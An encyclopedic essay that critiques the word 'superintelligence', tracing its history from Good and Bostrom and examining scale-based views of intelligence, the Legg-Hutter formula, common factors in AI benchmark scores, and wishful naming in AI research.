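# Critiques of the word "superintelligence" and of the picture of mind as a brain in a jar

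## What "ultraintelligent" and "superintelligence" were coined to mean

Superintelligence is hypothetical intelligence far above that of humans, or a machine or other system that has it. Most philosophers and AI researchers who use the word follow the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. The British statistician I. J. Good described nearly the same thing in 1965 and called it an "ultraintelligent machine". Both men worried that a machine more intelligent than its makers might go on to improve itself, and that people might then lose control of events.

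Critics of this vocabulary doubt that intelligence is one quantity that can rise without limit. They also doubt that it could rise in a machine without a body, a life or a society. The original definitions matter because some of these doubts apply to what Good and Bostrom wrote, and others only to later readings of it.

### An old word for God

The noun *superintelligence* is much older than the computer. Merriam-Webster dates its first known use to about 1822. Drawing on the Oxford English Dictionary, Nerlich (2024), in *Superintelligence*, reports that the 1822 quotation refers to God as "the Divine Superintelligence". From 1839 writers also used the word for spiritual or paranormal insight, and the plain sense of great intellectual power dates from around 1876. The prefix also moved away from religious meanings. Oxford University Press's *Super takes off* (2021) traces "super" as a description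 of people to 1599, when a writer credited women with "super humane and angelicall natures", and adds that the "super-man" of the late nineteenth century owed more to ideas of destiny and evolution than to divinity.

The prefix "super-" has always been ambiguous. It can mean above in place or in kind, as in "supernatural", or higher in amount or degree, as in "superabundant". A divine superintelligence presumably stood above human minds in kind. Neither the word nor its modern usage settles whether a machine would stand above them in kind or only in degree. Merriam-Webster's first sense covers an entity that surpasses humans either in overall intelligence or "in some particular measure of intelligence". A chess program meets the second of these criteria but falls far short of Bostrom's definition.

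Some press accounts credit the word "superintelligence" to the mathematician John von Neumann. Business Today's 2026 explainer *What is 'super intelligence'?* says he first used it in the early 1950s, but gives no source. He did not coin the word, which dictionaries date to some eighty years before his birth. The early texts closest to the machine sense do not support the claim either. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments about dangerous AI, quotes von Neumann from 1948 and 1949 on machines that build machines. He argued that an automaton below a certain level of complexity can only produce simpler automata, while one above it can produce something more complex than itself, and the process can become "explosive". These passages do not use the word "superintelligence".

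The other likely origin of the story is a tribute by von Neumann's friend Stanislaw Ulam, quoted in JF Ptak Science Books (2014). Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating technology and an approaching "essential singularity in the history of the race". He was paraphrasing, in a text published in 1958, after von Neumann's death, and the word he used was "singularity". *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) also quotes the passage. Its author, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, thought that von Neumann still meant normal progress, not the creation of superhuman intellect. The attribution is hearsay unless somebody produces a text from the early 1950s.

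### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking, defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". A machine that beats only the average person at everything doesn't meet this definition, nor does one that beats the best mathematician only at mathematics.

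Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine would do it better than the people who built it. It could design a machine better than any of theirs, and that machine could design a still better one. Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would "unquestionably" follow. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century. According to Muehlhauser's timeline, he had already sketched the explosion in 1959, but later writers nearly always start from the 1965 passage. The AI researcher François Chollet does so in his hostile 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*.

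Good's definition does not by itself imply an intelligence explosion. It implies that the machine can design better machines than human engineers can, but not that it can improve on its own design by a worthwhile margin, or that its successors can keep doing so. Suppose the first redesign brings a gain of one unit and each later redesign brings half the gain of the one before. The total gain then stays below two units however many generations follow. An explosion therefore requires the further premise that the gains do not shrink too fast.

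The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), divides the hypothesis into a quantity, a claim that this quantity will grow at an accelerating rate, and a claim that the growth will end in a break in human history. He remarks that Good's passage reads most naturally if there is one unambiguous concept of general intelligence and it applies to machines. He grants this for the sake of argument and disputes the claim about growth. He calculates that intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold at two per cent a year, and twenty years even if it doubled every two years. In a model from Bostrom's 2014 book, by contrast, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18. Thorstad objects that good ideas ordinarily get harder to find. For example, between 1971 and 2014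 the chip industry kept up Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity every two years, only by putting in vastly more labour and capital while the productivity of its research fell eighteen-fold.

A defender of Good can answer that the researchers in his scenario also improve, which no chip company could arrange. This is a fair argument that an intelligence explosion is possible, but it doesn't show that one would "unquestionably" happen, as Good claimed.

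David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, restates Good's argument and notes that the explosion is now often called the "singularity". Thorstad, citing Chalmers, concedes that a defender may be able to argue for an explosion without the concept of general intelligence. It might be enough that improving one narrower capacity, such as skill in designing AI systems, leads to further improvements in that capacity and in other abilities.

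Good treated intelligence as an amount, sometimes jokingly. He cited an estimate that John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and valued the ultraintelligent machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes", though he admitted that the value might be negative. He guessed that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. When he learned that a whale's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human's, he wondered whether some whales were already ultraintelligent.

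### Vinge, Bostrom and the forms of superintelligence

Vinge's term was "superhuman intelligence". Writing for a NASA symposium in 1993, he predicted that people would have the means to create it within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might happen in four ways. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, the link between a person and a computer might become so close that the user could reasonably be called superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. People are part of the superhuman system in all of these except the first, where a machine thinks by itself, and Vinge suspected that amplifying human intelligence would be a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence.

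Vinge also distinguished two meanings of "superhuman". A "weakly" superhuman mind is a human-equivalent mind running at a higher clock speed. "Strong superhumanity" is something more, though Vinge admitted that he could not say precisely what. As an illustration, he doubted that a thousand years of dog life, lived by a dog's mind running at very high speed, would add up to a single human insight. He thought most speculation about superintelligence had only the weak kind in view.

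Bostrom's definition came a few years later, and its wording has changed. In a paper of 1998, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, he described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field"; Nerlich quotes the sentence, which goes on to name scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as Business Today quotes it, the intellect "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" across virtually all domains. "Smarter" and "brains" have gone, and "performance" has come in. (The "Super Intelligence" of the United States government is another thing altogether, since the executive order quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* gives the term the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence.)

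The book distinguishes speed, collective and quality superintelligence, and Pablo (2022) lists the same three forms in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. It might read in an afternoon what would take a person a year. A collective superintelligence consists of many minds that together perform far better than any existing group, like a research institute with millions of able members and no trouble coordinating them. A quality superintelligence thinks better than people do, as people think better than chimpanzees, which could not learn algebra even with more time or in larger groups.

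Of these forms, quality is the most exposed to the objection that "super" assumes a scale. A clock can measure speed and a head count can measure the size of a collective, but nothing so simple measures the quality of thought. Quality is also the form closest to Vinge's strong superhumanity, which he could not define. People who say that a machine will be to us as we are to mice are talking about quality.

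### Intelligence as what a system achieves

The draft chapter *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* quotes Bostrom's early definition in full, including a qualification that leaves open whether the superintelligence is a digital computer, a network of computers, cultured brain tissue or something else, and whether it is conscious. The definition is therefore functional, meaning that it identifies intelligence by what a system achieves, regardless of what the system is made of or what, if anything, it experiences. Good's definition by "intellectual activities" is also functional, as is the measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007, which scores a system by its success in reaching goals.

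Bostrom's definition is attractive because it avoids the question of whether a machine could be conscious, on which philosophers disagree and have no agreed test. Vinge's first route required computers that are "awake", so he had to list Roger Penrose's and John Searle's arguments against machine minds among the reasons the singularity might never happen. Bostrom does not have to, because Penrose and Searle could both be right about consciousness and a machine might still design drugs or weapons better than any human laboratory. Its performance is what matters to someone who wants to know whether people could control it.

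Good drew the same distinction between ability and experience, most vividly in a 1970 passage that Muehlhauser quotes. He wrote that if machines took over and humans died out, the society of machines might carry on in a complex and interesting manner with "no one there to be interested". He called this a "zombie world", if machines cannot be conscious.

A drawback of defining intelligence as performance is that "it performs, but it does not understand" stops being an objection to calling a machine intelligent. A critic who wants to press the objection can reject the definition, which makes the dispute about what the word ought to mean. Or the critic can accept the definition and argue that a lack of understanding will eventually cause failure at some task, which experiments can help test. Writers on both sides shift between these two arguments. Good himself wrote that a behavioural interpretation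 of meaning was not enough for his purposes, and he gave much of his paper to a theory of how groups of neurons might store meanings.

### The jar, and three senses of "embodiment"

Critics use "brain in a jar" to name a picture of intelligence as something that belongs to an isolated thinker and can grow independently of the thinker's surroundings. The "brain in a vat" is a different idea, a thought experiment in which someone keeps a brain alive and feeds it artificial signals. Philosophers usually use it to ask how anyone can know that the outside world is real.

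The brain-in-a-jar criticism does not fit Good well. He wanted the artificial neural network "adequately integrated with its sensorium and motorium", meaning its input and output, so that it could learn from experience under reward and punishment, much as a child does. He added that teaching the first ultraintelligent machine would be easier if it were "somewhat of a robot", because what a robot does is concrete. Critics who think a mind needs a body are claiming much more than Good, who presented the robot body as a convenience.

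How much more depends on what "embodiment" means. In the most modest sense, to be embodied is to have sensors and limbs. A warehouse robot has a camera, wheels and a gripper, and a mouse has whiskers and paws. A chatbot only takes in and produces text, so it has no body in this sense.

Other writers mean acting and perceiving in a loop, so that what a system does changes what it senses next, and what it senses changes what it does. The mouse does this all the time. The robot does it while steering round a fallen box, but not while replaying a recorded movement with its camera off, even though it still has limbs. The chatbot is a harder case, because if its developers let it run a program, read the error message and try again, it acts and perceives in a loop of sorts without having any limbs.

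The most demanding sense is being alive. A mouse must keep eating, breathing and repairing its own tissue, or it soon dies. A robot with a flat battery can sit on a shelf for a month and work again after an hour of charging. Nothing the robot does keeps it in existence, and for some critics this is the difference that matters, because they think only a being with something to lose can care how things turn out.

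An argument for embodiment in one of these senses may not support the others. Experiments showing that animals must move about to learn to see would be evidence for the loop, but little evidence that metabolism matters. Adding arms to a language model answers critics who think a mind needs limbs, but not those who think it needs a life. Good used the phrase "physical embodiment" of meaning in yet another sense, to refer to the physical trace that stores a meaning. The chatbot has something of that kind on its chips.

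### What the critics object to

Behind the general unease about the vocabulary there are three complaints, and each can be right while the others are wrong.

The word "super" assumes a scale on which one mind can be placed far above another, but a mind may be ahead in some respects and behind in others. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* argues that there is no single continuum on which to line up caterpillars, bats and chimpanzees, which have strikingly different capacities that serve them well in their own lives. Bostrom's definition partly answers this objection. If a system outdoes people in every domain, it comes out ahead however the domains are weighted. "Virtually all" domains is slightly weaker, since someone could put great weight on whatever is missing, but the comparison with human beings can mostly do without a single scale. Good's intelligence explosion is harder to state without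 one, because it requires room above the first machine and some sense in which each successor ranks above the last.

Another complaint is that "intelligence" leaves out practical skill, judgement, wisdom, and knowledge that nobody can put into words. Bostrom's early definition did include general wisdom and social skills, but the same draft chapter objects that listing them doesn't explain them, and that it is hard to find specifics about what being "better" than people at them would mean.

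Another complaint is that the two parts of the word together suggest a mind without a body or a world. Neither Good nor Bostrom included isolation in his definition, so the evidence for this has to come from how people reason with the word. The chapter quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in 2024 looked forward to AI that would fix the climate, establish a space colony and discover all of physics. How much extra thinking could achieve toward those goals without laboratories, materials, money and other people's consent depends on the world as much as on the machine.

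A psychologist could believe that intelligence is a loose bundle of abilities and that a computer in a sealed room might have all of them. A biologist could believe that only living things have intelligence, and that it varies by degree along a single scale.

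## Whether intelligence is something a mind can have more of

Calling one mind superintelligent compared with another assumes that both have some of the same attribute, that minds can be ranked by it, and that the ranking extends well above the human level. Many critics of the word "superintelligence" think that intelligence is more like health than height. People can be ranked by height, although no human body could grow to five metres and still walk. But if one man has a weak heart and sound knees and his brother has the reverse, a doctor cannot say who is healthier without deciding how much a heart counts against a knee.

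### Ladders, car ratings and strange minds

Kevin Kelly disputed all of these assumptions in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), an essay on his website, The Technium. He complained that technical people draw intelligence as a single rising line, like loudness in decibels, from small animals through geniuses to something even more intelligent. In his view, this repeats an old mistake about evolution. People once placed fish, reptiles, mammals and humans on successive rungs of a ladder, but every living species is the product of the same three billion years of successful reproduction, so none is more evolved than another. He also argued that no one has evidence for ranking a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel, for example, can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could do.

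Kelly's comparison with evolution proves less than he wants it to, because equally evolved species can still be ranked by running speed. His squirrel example is stronger evidence, because squirrels are better than people at one kind of thinking and worse at most others.

Kelly also applied to minds the engineering maxim that improving one feature of a design means accepting less of another. He concluded that no single AI will do everything better than people do it, just as no single machine, after two hundred years of industry, beats an average person at every physical task. But such trade-offs hold between designs with similar resources. A modern phone is a better calculator, map and answering machine than the separate devices people bought in 1985, because its makers had vastly more transistors to work with. The maxim is a reason to expect specialised AI systems to beat general ones of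 the same size, but a poor reason to expect humans, who are generalists too, to stay ahead of both.

Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist, argued in 2026 that intelligence is many capacities and that some of them conflict. Exploring, for example, conflicts with using what one already knows. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter illustrate this conflict with numbers in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). One agent soon finds a way to earn 0.9 points a turn and sticks to it. Another spends 80 turns exploring, earning 0.2 a turn on average, and then knows how to earn 1.0. After 100 turns the first agent leads by about 90 points to 36, but after 1,000 turns the explorer leads by 936 to 900. Which agent is better depends on how many turns are counted. The conflict is serious for a person, who has only one life, but less so for software, since a company can set a thousand copies of a system exploring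 and let the rest use whatever they find.

The psychologist Steven Pinker accepts that intelligence tests measure something real in people, but he thinks "superintelligence" is an incoherent idea. His argument appears in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, a GPT-3-era blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who printed Pinker's statement and replied to it. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the statistical factor that summarizes this tendency *g*, for general intelligence. Pinker compares *g* to the overall score that a consumer magazine gives a car. Cars with powerful engines often have good sound systems too, so the score is useful to buyers. But it doesn't explain how an engine works, and nobody could design a "supervehicle" by imagining a higher score. Pinker adds that since the 1970s, simple programs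 have recalled strings of digits far better than any person, and that this ability, which IQ tests routinely measure, did not help cure cancer.

His other comparison is with Superman. Anyone can define a "superpower" as flight, enormous strength and X-ray vision, and would recognise it on sight. It doesn't follow that a single advanced physiology could produce all these abilities, or that athletes who took enough steroids would gain the other abilities too.

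Aaronson answered that an idea is coherent if people could recognise an instance of it, and that by this standard even a perpetual motion machine is coherent, though physics rules it out. He would recognise as superintelligent a being that exceeded John von Neumann in understanding and insight by as much as von Neumann exceeded an average person. Whether such a being is physically possible depends partly on brains, and Aaronson thought the human brain was unlikely to be the maximum. The width of the birth canal, the need to move about and a limited energy supply all restricted its size, and evolution did not select it for skill at algebraic number theory. This also answers Kelly, who had asked why humans could not already be at the limit. It is a good argument that greater intelligence than ours is possible, though it doesn't show how much greater.

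Argument alone cannot easily settle whether one thing underlies a list of abilities. Aaronson imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic asking why a single device should play music, keep a calendar, carry messages and do difficult sums. The question would have been reasonable, but the general-purpose computer does all of these things. Pinker's counterexample was the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaner, which people in the 1960s confidently expected and nobody has found worth building. The computer at least shows that one mechanism can provide a whole list of wished-for abilities, so the comparison with Superman cannot decide the matter by itself.

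In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject what they call the linear model, on which all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. They point out that talk of an intelligence explosion sometimes relies on this model, because a curve of exponential growth needs a quantity on its vertical axis. They object that "human level", the usual landmark on the line, is vague and that people tend to move it when a machine reaches it, as happened with chess. More fundamentally, they doubt that intelligence is a unified thing that a line could measure. Someone could list every kind of mental task, give each a weight, and calculate that a system has an intelligence of 3.56, but an equally reasonable list with other weights would give a very different figure.

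They expect AI to have "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks, subhuman at others, and prone to errors that few people would make. They warn against reading much into the errors. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle looks stupid, but people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a machine's high score on an IQ test is no evidence that it can do the other things that high-scoring people can do.

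Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that people will probably keep some advantages for as long as their architecture differs from that of machines. This does not follow from the strangeness of machine intelligence alone, because a system could have a thoroughly unfamiliar profile of abilities and still exceed the human level in every one.

### A formula and the choice inside it

Legg and Hutter tried to do what these critics think impossible, which is to give any agent whatever a single score for intelligence. Their informal definition is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formula is:

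Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

π stands for the agent, which can be a program, a person pressing buttons, or anything else that turns what has happened so far into a next action. Each μ is an environment, which returns an observation and a reward after every action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins after a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one. If they are biased, a good player will notice and change the guess. V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Σ sums the results over every environment that a computer could simulate.

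The remaining term, 2^(−K(μ)), is the weight of an environment μ, where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple environments count for far more than complicated ones. The weights have to be unequal because there are infinitely many environments and the total must be finite. Legg and Hutter defend this particular weighting with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, a sensible person asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58.

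The score always lies between 0 and 1, so on this measure at least, intelligence cannot grow without limit. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment.

A toy case with two environments shows how the weights work. Agent A scores 0.9 in the first environment and 0.3 in the second, while agent B scores 0.4 and 0.9. If the first environment takes one bit to describe and the second takes two, their weights are 0.5 and 0.25. A's total is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.525, against 0.425 for B, so A is more intelligent. If the weights are swapped, A gets 0.375 and B gets 0.55, so B is more intelligent, even though neither agent has changed. A scores higher only if the first environment's weight is more than 1.2 times the second's.

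The weights can change because the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. They considered this a minor matter because any general-purpose computer can imitate any other using a translating program of fixed length, so changing the machine can alter K by at most that length. But K is in the exponent, so a difference of ten bits multiplies or divides a weight by about a thousand. In the toy case, one bit each way is enough to reverse the ranking.

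Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, call the score "entirely subjective" because it depends so heavily on the choice of reference machine. AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter designed, gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine. Whatever AIXI does first, there is some environment in which that action leads to no reward ever after and any other action leads to full reward forever. Leike and Hutter choose a reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight. On that machine, AIXI scores close to 0, while agents that begin differently score close to 1. They also prove that for every agent a computer could run, including one that does nothing, there is a reference machine on which it gets almost the highest possible score.

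A defender can say that such machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. They describe a failed attempt by Markus Müller and add that a rule such as "choose a machine that translates easily into this one" only pushes the choice back a step. Finding a natural machine would still leave other objections. One is the bias towards easy worlds. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments take more than 100 bits to describe, yet the simpler ones determine nearly all of an agent's score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor itself.

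### Being ahead everywhere

Now add agent C, which scores 0.95 in both environments. Its total is 0.7125 with either set of weights, and it beats A and B under any positive weights because it outscores both in each environment. The doctor can likewise say that a woman with a sound heart and sound knees is healthier than either brother. The main reply to Kelly, Pinker, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel uses the same reasoning. A system can be called superintelligent without a single scale if it is better than people at everything that matters. Bostrom's 2014 wording, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote it, refers to "virtually all domains of interest".

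The words "of interest" are essential. Leike and Hutter proved that if every environment a computer could simulate counts, no agent can match another in every environment and beat it in some. If two agents behave differently, there is some situation in which they first choose different actions. However capable the stronger agent is, some environment leads both agents to that situation, then rewards the weaker one for ever for its choice and gives the stronger one nothing.

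So somebody has to leave out worlds that reward one arbitrary gesture, which is reasonable because nobody lives in one. But this makes superintelligence relative to a list of domains that people draw up. Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to human-centred standards when the question is what general intelligence is. For someone who worries about losing control to machines, a human-centred list is the right one. It would include persuasion, engineering, planning and whatever else human control depends on, and could safely omit a squirrel's skill with acorns.

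Without a scale, many pairs of minds, like A and B, cannot be ranked. Even when two minds can be ranked, as C and A can, we cannot say by how much one exceeds the other. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a forum post, makes this point about the measures in current use. Someone who answers six questions out of ten is not 50 per cent better at mathematics than someone who answers four. Chess players' Elo ratings give the odds that one will beat another, which is a real quantity but not a unit of ability. The word "greatly" in Bostrom's definition therefore stays vague. This hardly matters if the question is whether a machine could outwit us, but it matters a good deal for the intelligence explosion, because a claim that intelligence will double every so many months needs a unit.

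### Why scores rise together

Critics who say that intelligence is many things also have to explain why people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reviews the evidence in humans. The correlations are overwhelmingly positive across test batteries, populations and cultures, and a single component typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance. Chilson and Schwitzgebel rely on the psychologist Howard Gardner, who held that human intellectual skills correlate poorly, but most of the evidence contradicts this claim.

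Suppose a hundred people take twelve tests, and a statistician looks for the weighted sum of the twelve scores that captures the largest share of the variance. That share would be little more than a twelfth if the tests were unrelated, and 100% if each person got the same result on every test.

Researchers have now done this many times with language models instead of people. The research organisation Epoch AI computes a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, from 39 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems. According to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component of the underlying data captures about half the variance. Other studies report a larger share. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70 per cent, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026)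 reports 75 per cent for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found 79.4 per cent on twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work or the use of software tools. Krakauer found 90 per cent, but with only five benchmarks and 19 models.

These figures are not strictly comparable because some come from principal components and others from factor analysis. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that principal components treat all the variation in scores as variation in something shared, even when it comes from the odd phrasing of one test's instructions, while factor analysis sets such quirks aside. Still, the general picture does not depend on the method. Epoch AI's simple rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks have a median of 0.73, and they are nearly as high between different subjects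 (0.68) as within the same one (0.79).

Some of this agreement arises because newer models are better at almost everything. Epoch AI itself warns that a data set spanning several years will therefore show strong correlations whatever the tests measure. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the share of the first component fell from 90 to 77 per cent. When Zhu made a similar adjustment, the leading factor's share fell by 14.9 percentage points from 74.5 per cent, just short of the 15 points he had set in advance as the threshold for a large effect. Both studies still found a sizeable common factor after the adjustment.

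Chilson and Schwitzgebel wrote that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that abilities correlate weakly. On these benchmarks the abilities correlate strongly, so one number loses less information than their argument suggests, though it still loses some. Zhu hid each benchmark in turn and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven. With the linear methods that worked best, three factors predicted the hidden scores somewhat better than one, but with another family of methods one factor predicted them better.

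A common factor in test scores need not reflect a single underlying ability. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce nearly the same scores. In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers who improve it improve everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Epoch found a small clue in the second component of its data. Models that scored high on this component were good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks, but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague remarked that the pattern described Claude, the model family from Anthropic, which had concentrated on software work. If one deep ability governed everything, that concentration should have improved mathematics too. Epoch takes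 this as slight evidence for the contingent world, and notes that heavy spending on specialised training data may be better evidence.

Pinker's car rating fits the contingent world. Manufacturers who spend more on engines also spend more on sound systems, so the overall score goes up even though there is no such thing as general car quality. Scores in that world can still keep rising as long as someone keeps funding the improvements. A machine that surpassed people in every domain because its makers had laboriously trained it in each would still meet Bostrom's definition. But its gains in one domain would not carry over to the others without further training, and an explosion of general intelligence seems to require that they do.

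None of these studies places people and machines on a common scale. Their samples consist of models, and models may not differ from one another along the same dimension as people do. *CogBattery* (2026) compares 54 models with people on tasks from human cognitive testing. It finds that the first component accounts for only 39 per cent of the variance among models and that there is a second dimension. Scores on working-memory tasks correlate at about 0.32 in people but only 0.08 in models. A model can be far ahead of other models without having a clear place in the human ranking, and the statistics do not refute this part of Pinker's complaint.

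### Research mathematics and ordinary puzzles

The models of 2026 are a fair test for both sides. Most people could not begin on any of the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's collection of research-level mathematics. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems, then solved the last problem no AI had solved.

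AI systems have done less well at other things that people find easy. In February 2026, Chilson and Schwitzgebel mentioned reliably interpreting everyday visual scenes and performing feats of manual dexterity. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in September 2026 that the same GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely, and 99.9 per cent when it ran inside software with memory features that OpenAI had designed.

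This is roughly what Chilson and Schwitzgebel predicted, and not what we would expect if machines climbed a ladder of intelligence past the village idiot and then past Einstein. A system that does research mathematics but fumbles a puzzle has no sensible place on that ladder. Comparing it with an ordinary person is like comparing agent A with agent B.

Their defence of odd failures is weaker for superintelligence, however. Failing at one task doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, because they define general intelligence by breadth and every mind has gaps. But a superintelligent system must be ahead of people in virtually all domains, so a lasting failure in a domain that matters counts against calling a system superintelligent. A robot that cannot reliably fold laundry or thread a needle might still be generally intelligent, but it would not be ahead of people in every domain.

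The uneven profile does not show that the gaps will last. Someone who saw the first FrontierMath results in the summer of 2025 could have listed research mathematics as a lasting human strength, and would have been wrong within about fourteen months. Kelly's statement that no single entity will do everything we do better is the same kind of forecast, though it still holds for every existing machine. The profile shows that abilities need not arrive in the human order, but it leaves open whether they will all arrive.

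### Faster equipment or better thought

The two ARC-AGI-3 scores come from the same model, which did far better with different software around it. This lends some support to another objection, that "super" describes better equipment rather than better thought. Computers are faster than brains, hold more in memory, do not tire and can run in many copies. On this view, they would do the same kinds of thinking as people, with more resources.

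That is roughly correct for the speed and collective forms of superintelligence, as Bostrom's own labels reflect. The dispute is about quality superintelligence. The Legg–Hutter measure is useful here, despite its problems with weights, because speed has no effect on it. Agent and environment take turns, and the environment waits for as long as the agent needs. An agent that made the same choices a million times faster would get the same score. If one agent scores higher than another in some environment, it can only be because it chooses better, so it is at least possible to describe better thought separately from faster thought.

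People who think that only the equipment differs sometimes ask whether a human being could do the same work given unlimited time. This test is too easy to pass. With enough time and paper, a clerk who doesn't know chess could carry out every step of a chess program by hand and beat the world champion. The same is true of any skill a computer could have, so the test would count every such skill as mere equipment and distinguish nothing. Kelly, who is himself a critic of the idea of superintelligence, adds that all computers are equivalent only if they have unlimited time and memory, which nothing real has.

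Equipment is no easier to separate from thought in people. In his statement to Aaronson, Pinker described *g* as a measure of processing efficiency, such as the speed of neural transmission and the amount of neural tissue. If he is right, much of von Neumann's advantage over an average person was also equipment, yet people call the result intelligence.

There is also some evidence that extra resources can change what a system does well, not only how fast it works. From late 2024 developers released "reasoning models", which spend more computing time on each answer. Krakauer compared models from different periods on four benchmarks. Among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, one component accounted for 92 per cent of the variance. Among models released after September 2024 the figure was 64 per cent, and a second dimension had appeared, which seemed to separate long chains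 of reasoning from breadth of recall. If the extra time had only let the models do the same thinking more thoroughly, one might have expected the old ordering to hold. But the later group contained just four models, and their developers had also trained them differently, so the change cannot be attributed to extra time alone.

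## What the word "intelligence" leaves out

Good, Bostrom, and Legg and Hutter all defined intelligence by what a system achieves. But in ordinary speech, an intelligent person also understands things and usually has some good judgment. Critics complain that people may call a machine intelligent because it succeeds at tasks, then assume it has the other qualities they associate with the word.

### Programs called UNDERSTAND

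An early version of this complaint came from inside AI research. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) mocked colleagues for giving pieces of code names such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL", which he called "wishful mnemonics". A researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he needed to show, and may mislead himself as well as others. McDermott advised him to call it "G0034" instead, and then try to convince somebody that G0034 did any part of understanding. Still, he wrote at the end of the paper that most AI researchers were responsible and did good work, and that other fields probably had faults just as bad.

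In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell found wishful mnemonics throughout modern AI. An IBM executive said that its Watson program could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds. A DeepMind researcher said that the Go program AlphaGo "thought" near the end of a match that it would win. Researchers also name tests after the skills they hope to measure. When programs beat the human scores on tests of "reading comprehension", news outlets ran headlines saying that computers were getting better than humans at reading. But the tests covered only a limited version of the skill, and programs could succeed on many of them through statistical shortcuts, such as learning that the right answer tends to share the most words with the question.

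Defenders usually reply that such words are shorthand and that engineers know it. Mitchell answers that the public does not know this, and that the shorthand can also affect how experts think about their own systems.

A better reply is that McDermott's own wording allows that a program might one day deserve its name, since he said that the researcher was begging the question "until proven innocent". In 2021 Mitchell listed carrying on a conversation among the things that were hardest for machines, and chatbots now do it with millions of people. Suppose G0034 answers questions about a new novel, explains its jokes and corrects a reader who has confused two characters. Someone who still refuses to say that it reads should give a reason too. Even so, the old headlines were wrong, because the tests behind them were poor evidence of reading.

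Wishful naming is one of four fallacies that Mitchell blames for overconfident forecasts about AI. Another is the belief that every success on a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence. The engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Researchers also tend to assume that whatever is hard for people is hard for machines, but chess turned out to be much easier for machines than walking down a crowded pavement.

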